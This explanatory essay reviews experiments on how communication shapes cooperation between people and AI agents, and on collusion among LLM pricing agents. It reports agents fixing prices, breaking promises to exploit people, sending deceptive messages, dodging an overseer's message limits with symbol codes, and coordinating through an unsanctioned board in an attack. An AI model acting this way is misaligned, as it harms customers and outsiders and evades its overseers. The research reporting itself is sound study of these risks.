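Anwar and Georgalos told 234 participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and let them write to it freely. Each participant played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs that Dvorak and Fehrler had used. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The games had no random errors, and each began with a new GPT-5.2 agent that had no memory of earlier games.

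One group played in silence, one chatted for three minutes before each game, and one chatted for two minutes before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person for 40 seconds before every round.

| | Silent AI | AI, chat before each game | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants cooperated | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| in the first round | 58% | 92% | 89% | 83% |
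| in the last three games | 55% | 84% | 83% | 80% |
| Both players cooperated | 45% | 81% | 83% | 69% |

A single chat before the game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and chatting every round added less than one more point. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment with human pairs, chatting every round added about 11 points, but those players also had to deal with random errors.

People who could chat cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another person. Cooperation was 8 points higher with the AI (95% interval roughly 0 to 17). In the last three games the difference was 3 points (about −7 to 13), so experienced players may still cooperate slightly less with an AI than with a person.

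Both groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the silent group and the human pairs played in Birmingham. Differences between students at the two universities could therefore have affected both comparisons. Anwar and Georgalos consider this unlikely because the universities have similar students. Such differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but they could more easily explain one of 8.

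The experiment also can't show that chat removed a machine penalty, because no human pairs played in silence. Anwar and Georgalos see a sign of the penalty in how often people defected against a silent AI that began by cooperating. But Dvorak and Fehrler's silent human pairs cooperated only 26% of the time, compared with 49% in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. Errors in Dvorak and Fehrler's game made cooperation riskier, so neither result shows whether there was a penalty.

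### How people played against the AI

The AI cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games in every condition. Cooperation broke down in 64% of the silent games, 27% of those with one chat and 32% of those with chat every round. Of the games where it broke down, the person defected first in 99.6% of the silent ones, 81.5% of those with one chat and 95% of those with chat every round.

To estimate people's strategies, Anwar and Georgalos calculated how well each of six simple rules would explain a participant's choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. They then found the mix of rules that best fitted each group:

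| Estimated strategy | Silent AI | AI, chat before each game | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Copy the partner's last move | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Cooperate until betrayed | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Two other conditional rules | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

The clearest change is that people who could chat almost never followed a rule of always defecting. Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people who can chat every round tend to reciprocate with a person but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The evidence for unconditional cooperation is weaker, because even in the group where it was most common, more than half of the participants fitted a conditional rule.

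The cooperative rules also prescribe different moves only after someone has defected, and only about 16% of rounds in the two groups that chatted with the AI came after a defection. If no one defects, a player who would retaliate after the first defection makes the same moves as a player who would always cooperate.

### Who kept promises and who made threats

Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept 94 to 98% of their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine statements by people and by the AI, GPT-5.2, which made nearly all of them. When players could chat every round, about 544 of the 558 messages that contained a threat came from the AI. The 50% rate comes from 108 of these messages, so it mostly reflects how GPT-5.2 behaved.

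It may also understate how reliable the AI's threats were. When a player had made a threat and the partner had defected in the previous round, the researchers checked whether the player defected in the next move. An AI that offered a fresh start but threatened to punish another defection would seem not to have carried out its threat.

Anwar and Georgalos counted only conditional promises, such as a promise to cooperate if the partner does, and people seldom made these. A broader category, any commitment to an action, includes about 190 of people's messages and about 475 of the AI's in the chats before each game. Only about 32 of these messages came before a defection in the first round. Even if people had sent all 32, they would have cooperated after at least 83% of their commitments.

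People wrote to the AI differently than to each other. Messages between people had a median length of two words and almost never stated a rule for the whole game. In the chats before each game with the AI, the AI stated such a rule 98% of the time and its human partners did so 21%. People also discussed payoffs more with the AI, perhaps because it wrote long strategic messages.

### Does talk work by coordination here?

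Anwar and Georgalos argue that talking with the AI works mainly by helping people settle on cooperation. The AI states a simple rule and follows it, so people have little to discuss once the game has begun. This would explain why a single chat worked as well as repeated chats.

The payoffs support this explanation. Cooperating with a partner that retaliates earns more than always defecting, so people mainly needed to know how the AI would respond. People who could chat with the AI learned this at once, while those who played in silence had to find out for themselves. Mutual cooperation in the silent group rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

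But keeping a promise was also the profitable choice, so these results can't show whether promises mattered in their own right. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people feel bound by a promise to a machine, which fits poorly with their view that talk works only by helping people coordinate.

One-shot games distinguish better between the two explanations, because a player earns more by defecting even when the AI is certain to cooperate. Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) found that communication increased people's cooperation with language models in one-shot games too. Coordination between players who care only about their own payoffs can't explain this. At least some people must be reluctant to exploit an AI that has agreed to cooperate, or to break their word to it.

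Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested what kind of agent brings out this reluctance. Their 1,152 participants, mostly students in China, played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each time. Before each round, both players sent two messages. The AI partners used GPT-4 with one of three personas:

- The cooperative persona aimed for the best joint result, and these agents always cooperated and kept their promises.
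- The selfish persona aimed only for its own payoff, and these agents usually defected.
- The fair persona balanced both aims, with slightly more weight on its own payoff. These agents usually cooperated but occasionally broke a promise.

When people knew they were playing with machines, they cooperated about as much with the fair agents as with other people. They cooperated less with the cooperative agents (d = −0.52) and least with the selfish ones. People commonly agreed to cooperate with all three kinds of agent, but they broke their promises more often with the cooperative agents than with the fair ones.

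In a one-shot dilemma, being sure that a partner will cooperate also helps someone who plans to exploit that partner. This may be why the cooperative agents did not do best, even though people could be sure of them.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents did better because they behaved more like people, who cooperate but stop when others don't reciprocate. People who played with these agents also expected other participants to cooperate more. But the personas differed in several ways at once, so something about the fair agents other than breaking promises may have encouraged cooperation. The result therefore doesn't show that developers should make agents break promises.

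The main results were similar when participants didn't know whether their partners were people or machines, so participants may have been responding more to how the agents behaved than to the label "machine".

Reliable agents seem to do better when people deal with them repeatedly. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80% of people proposed, promised and chose cooperation when their partner did the same and kept its commitments across trials, whether that partner was a person or an AI. GPT-5.2 could respond to a defection in the next round, whereas people in the experiment by Wang and colleagues moved on to a new partner. An AI that always keeps its word can therefore be a good long-term partner but easy to exploit in a single encounter.

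### Promises that an AI wrote

People can also use AI to write promises to each other. In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) tested this in an online version of Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, with about 180 pairs in each condition. In one condition, B could write a message to A. In another, B could also choose to send one of five promises written by ChatGPT instead, and A knew B had this option.

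| | A went in | B rolled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 42% | 46% | 19% |
| B's own words | 56% | 66% | 39% |
| B's own words or ChatGPT's | 51% | 76% | 42% |

Offering Bs ready-made messages from ChatGPT raised the share who made a promise from 56% to 82%, and only about one in ten of those who promised wrote their own message. People kept their promises about equally often whether they had written them (79%) or chosen them from ChatGPT's messages (78%). Less trustworthy people were no more likely than others to use ChatGPT's messages.

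Bogliacino and colleagues conclude that people believed AI-written promises less, but the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. A went in after 62% of promises when B had to write them and 57% when ChatGPT's were available. In a separate test, 99 people were hardly better than chance at telling human messages from ChatGPT's. Readers who can't tell who wrote a promise may trust all promises slightly less once they know AI could have written them.

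Silence may have become more suspicious too. When ChatGPT's promises were available, only 9 of the 32 As who received no message went in.

In this experiment, a person still made the choice and was responsible for keeping the promise, so the results show little about whether people would trust an AI's promise about its own actions.

### If the AI is set to exploit people

The selfish agents that Wang and colleagues tested used conversation to exploit people. They reached agreements about as often as people did with each other, then frequently broke them. Participants rated the agents' messages as nearly equal in quality to human ones, so they had little warning from the writing. Over ten rounds, people cooperated less with these agents than with any other partner and broke more of their own promises. Someone who met such an agent only once couldn't learn from experience.

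In a repeated game, exploiting people earns more than cooperating with them only if enough of them fail to retaliate. With the payoffs that Anwar and Georgalos used, an AI that always defects earns an average of 185 points from someone who always cooperates, but only 105 from someone who cooperates until betrayed. Honest cooperation earns 150 from either. Exploitation therefore earns more if over 56% of people cooperate unconditionally.

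The estimate for people who chatted every round was 40%, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 63%. This estimate doesn't predict how they would treat an exploitative AI, because their AI partner rarely defected first. Many would probably stop cooperating once an AI betrayed them. The harm might also extend to other people, since Harrell and Traeger (2025) found that experiences with cooperative or uncooperative bots affected how people later treated one another.

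### From mixed pairs to pairs of agents

In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, chat mainly changed how people played. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened with cooperation, even without chat. Two such agents would probably cooperate from the start without talking, so chat could do little to increase their cooperation.

GPT-5.2 agents told to maximise their payout contributed almost nothing in Shi and colleagues' public-goods game, so this willingness to cooperate is not a fixed trait of the model. An agent that cooperates with customers may not cooperate with another company's agent, especially if its instructions or the payoffs differ.

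Talk might help agents more after a defection. When GPT-5.2 couldn't chat, it punished a defection for 2.4 rounds on average, and often until the game ended. With chat every round, punishment lasted 0.85 rounds on average. Two silent agents could therefore turn one mistaken defection into a long conflict, as Akata and colleagues' results for GPT-4 also suggest. Messages would let them explain the mistake and return to cooperation, although an agent could also give a false explanation to escape punishment.

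The older algorithm S# provides a useful design for such agents. In the 2017 preprint of *Cooperating with Machines*, pairs of S# agents cooperated much more than pairs of people. According to Crandall and colleagues, this was because S# rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established and usually did what it had proposed. They estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well if people had done the same.

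S#'s moves usually match its messages because the same strategy produces both. A language-model agent can write a message and choose its move in separate steps, with nothing to make them match. Developers could have the agent choose a plan first, then use that plan to produce both the message and the move.

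## Talk that helps a group at others' expense

Competing firms face a prisoner's dilemma. They all earn more if they all charge a high price, but each can earn even more by undercutting the others. A group that cooperates in the public-goods game raises its earnings from 40 to 64 without harming anyone outside the group, but firms that cooperate to keep prices high take the extra money from their customers, which is why most countries forbid competitors to agree on prices.

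### Chat between competing firms

In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had students at the University of Exeter act as firms in markets of two, four, six or eight. Firms had no production costs, and in each period every firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100. All 300 simulated customers bought from the cheapest firm, and firms that tied for cheapest split the customers equally.

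If four firms all charge 100, each earns 7,500. A firm that cuts its price to 99 earns 29,700 and leaves the others with nothing. In a single period, this temptation should drive the price down to 0 or 1.

The firms stayed together for at least 20 periods, after which there was a 5/6 chance of each further period. Suppose they charge 100 until someone undercuts and then compete their profits away in every later period. A firm that sticks to 100 earns 1/n of the market's profit each period, while one that undercuts gets nearly all of it once. If the chance of another period is δ, sticking to 100 pays when

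(1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The table compares this threshold with the average prices customers paid when firms played in silence and when the same firms could later chat anonymously for a minute before each period.

| Firms | Chance of another period needed | Price in silence | Price with chat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.1 |
| 4 | 75% | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
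| 6 | 83% | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 88% | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets. The increase was largest with four firms, because two firms already kept prices fairly high without talking, and larger groups struggled to keep prices up even when they could talk. In theory, eight firms shouldn't have been able to collude at all, because a 5/6 chance of another period is below the threshold they need to sustain collusion. Chat still raised their average price to 55, although the price fell over time.

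The firms with the most to gain from an illegal conversation may therefore not be the ones that find collusion easiest. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) make this argument in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, using markets in which firms choose quantities instead of prices.

Most groups used the chat to agree on a price of 100, and 14 of the 24 markets reached it in the first period with chat. Firms in five markets took turns charging 99 and getting all the customers while the others charged 100. No firm broke a turn-taking agreement. Firms rarely made threats, and they often used the chat to apologise or to restore an agreement after someone had undercut the others.

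Prices stayed high after the chat closed. Four-firm markets that talked first and then played in silence averaged a price of 67 during the silent period, compared with 6 in markets that hadn't talked yet. Playing more rounds can't explain the difference, because markets that never talked averaged below 6 in both halves of the experiment.

No real customers lost money, so the students had less reason to hold back than a manager who knows who will pay. Under the experiment's payoffs, talk that raises the price from 6 to 81 would transfer about 22,600 per period from 300 customers to the firms.

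### Free wording against a menu

At Brown University, chat raised contributions to a public good while numerical messages did not. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) found a similar difference in price-fixing and examined which messages mattered.

Their 346 students played 20 rounds, each with a new partner. A round had two periods, and in each period both players chose a low, medium or high price. If both chose high in both periods, each earned 60 and then 120, or 180 in total. A player who chose medium in the first period against a partner who chose high earned 114. What happened next determined whether this paid:

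- If both then chose low, the cheater earned another 30, for a total of 144.
- If both then chose medium, the cheater earned another 90, for a total of 204.

An agreement on high prices is worth keeping only under a threat to answer cheating with a low price. The threat is credible because, in the second period, a low price is the best reply to a low price.

All players spent the first ten rounds in silence, and by round ten only 4% chose the high price in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then let some of them communicate:

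| Messages allowed | Pairs that agreed on first-period prices | High first-period prices by round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | almost none |
| Menu of first-period prices | 51% | almost none |
| Menu that also covered the second period | 55% | 12% |
| Chat before the first period | 98% | 72% |
| Chat before each period | 100% | the most, with no decline along the way |

With the larger menu, players could make the threat that worked, which was to punish cheating by choosing low, but they seldom did. 90% of their threats were to choose medium, which wasn't harsh enough. In the chat before the first period, by contrast, every explicit threat was to choose low. Receiving one lowered the estimated probability of cheating by 26 percentage points. Players who sent such a threat were 40 points less likely to cheat, and those who promised to be trustworthy were 19 points less likely. Receiving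 a promise had no significant effect on cheating.

Threats can't explain why collusion jumped as soon as chat became available, because hardly anyone made them in those rounds. They became more common later, when collusion recovered after a decline. As with promises, the figures for people who sent threats may partly reflect what kind of person sends them.

Numerical messages may have failed at Brown because participants couldn't use them to propose a plan for the whole group. But participants in this experiment could express both the plan and the right threat with the larger menu, so a lack of suitable messages isn't the whole explanation. People seem to work out better agreements when they have to put them in their own words. A language model that can calculate which threat is harsh enough might do just as well with a menu, so this part of the human result may not apply to AI agents.

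In theory, chat between the two periods should have destroyed collusion, because after someone cheats, both players do better by forgiving and choosing high than by carrying out the punishment, which makes the threat of punishment empty. Players did often forgive, but 73% of those who had been cheated also told the cheater off, in one case with "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". Most players never cheated in a way that drew such a message, perhaps because they wanted to avoid it. The 20 players who did receive one went on cheating about half the time. It is unclear whether scolding would deter a language model, since being scolded doesn't lower the model's payoff in the game.

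In other experiments with people, the effect of communication on prices also depended on the content of the messages. Andres found that communication raised prices only when it was very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave. In *Communication and Market Sharing*, Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) found that prices rose only slightly when firms could exchange hard (verifiable) information, but substantially when they could exchange soft (unverifiable) information.

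### High prices without a conversation

Language models can reach high prices without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. Their instructions were to seek high long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

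Fish and colleagues found prices above the competitive level with both prompts they tested. One prompt repeated that profit was the goal, and the other stated that a lower price usually sells more. The first led to higher prices than the second and to profits close to those of a monopoly, although neither prompt included instructions about cooperating with the competitor. The researchers also reset games to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so text about avoiding price wars was at least part of the cause. A later version of the study also found high prices with GPT-5.2.

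Pairs of people also kept prices well above the competitive level without communicating, so these results don't show that models are more prone to collude than people. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* reports that two copies of Llama-3.3-70B set lower prices than pairs of human players did. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that collusion between agents weakens when the firms' agents differ from one another.

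Prices can be high without a cartel, in which firms keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent to cut its price in the copy, and comparing its rival's behavior in the two versions. Of the nine models they tested this way without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. Others followed fixed habits, such as pricing near a particular number whatever the currency. One small model charged so much that it earned less than it would have under ordinary competition.

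Tran and Yu then trained this small model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Trained against copies of itself, the model learned to charge a fixed markup whatever its rival did. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but not to punish. Against one that kept undercutting, it learned to match the cuts. The same model can therefore learn quite different behaviour depending on the rival it trains against. If an agent charges a high price simply because it learned to in training, closing its message channel won't bring the price down.

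### Sellers that can message each other

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared sellers with and without a message channel. Five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In the main comparison, all the agents used GPT-4.1, and the prompt didn't suggest that sellers use messages to collude.

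Sellers that could message each other asked for higher and more similar prices, and their private reasoning showed more intent to coordinate. Agrawal and colleagues also tested what happened when an overseer read the messages and when the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that didn't keep profit margins healthy.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
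| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages raised the average trade price by less than $3, and the intervals around the two averages overlap, with ten sessions per condition. The sellers also seem to have earned less when they could talk, although that difference is uncertain. Dividing total profit by the average profit on a trade suggests they made about 43 trades with messages and 79 without. With messages, they asked for more than many buyers would pay. Every missed trade wastes $20 that a buyer and a seller could have shared, so unsuccessful collusion can hurt both sides.

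The overseer warned sellers that they could lose their licence for colluding and, after detecting a clear case of collusion, limited everyone to five characters per message. Sellers then tried to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow for lower prices, but were less successful. But when the chief executive also applied pressure, prices were as high as they were without an overseer. Oversight may do little if an agent's instructions include a penalty for competing.

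Agents also propose price-fixing in longer and less scripted simulations. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that each ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Their instructions were to make a profit, with no mention of collusion or deception. In one email, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent invited a Gemini 3 Pro agent to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, "to keep margins healthy for everyone".

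Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, a category that covers collusion, manipulation, threats and, most commonly, false claims. An agent that had received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. The study can't show how much the emails raised prices, because it counted proposals to fix prices whether or not anyone followed them, and every agent could send emails.

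None of these experiments compares sellers who can write freely to each other with sellers who must choose from a menu of messages. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a test with only a menu, in which sellers can announce that they will be truthful, be deceptive or sell at a loss to attract buyers, or can stay silent. Adding a group that could write freely would show whether models depend on open conversation as much as Cooper and Kühn's students did.

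### Other kinds of outsiders

Cooperation within a group can harm others besides customers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents compete for a limited supply of cheap computing time. Two agents could end up moving each other forward in the queue while delaying everyone else. Telling agents to be fair was often not enough when they still gained from unfair behaviour and nothing prevented it.

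In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four agents fight over a map, and the first to conquer two secretly assigned regions wins. Any two players can negotiate privately, but nothing enforces their agreements. Agents that could negotiate won 22.2% of their games. When O'Neill and colleagues made one agent an outsider by barring it from negotiating, it won only 12.3%. The others may have allied against it, but it also could not ask them for troops or information.

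The agents sent a deceptive message in about 20% of negotiations. They kept about 70% of their agreements, compared with 65% for people, but this difference could be due to chance. Prompting agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate to 32.7%. Only one player can win, so any advantage from talking comes at the other players' expense.

Something similar has happened outside a game. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and that many of them had joined an attack on another company.

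### Who bears the cost

Agents that share a fishery and agents that fix prices can send nearly the same messages. In both "Let's all put in 10" and "everyone sell for 100", the sender names an action and asks the whole group to take it. In the vending simulation, agents could use the same email system to combine orders to meet a supplier's minimum, which Li and colleagues regard as harmless, or to fix the prices their customers paid.

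Developers therefore can't get useful cooperation without the harmful kind just by opening or closing a communication channel. Limiting agents to short or numerical messages may weaken a cartel, but the human results suggest it would also weaken cooperation over a shared resource. Training agents to keep their word has the same drawback, because they would also keep agreements made within a cartel.

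To predict whether talk will do good, developers have to count the payoffs of everyone the agreement affects. In the public-goods game at Brown, each token contributed adds 0.6 to the total payoff. In Fonseca and Normann's market, a higher price adds nothing to the total, because the firms gain only what their customers lose. In the double auction, prices that buyers refuse to pay reduce the total.

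An agent might make this distinction itself if its training taught it to consider people outside the group. Researchers could test this with a public-goods game in which the money added to the pool comes either from the experimenter or from a third person who can't take part in the conversation. The agents' payoffs would be the same in both versions, so any difference in what they agree to do would come from concern for the person who pays.
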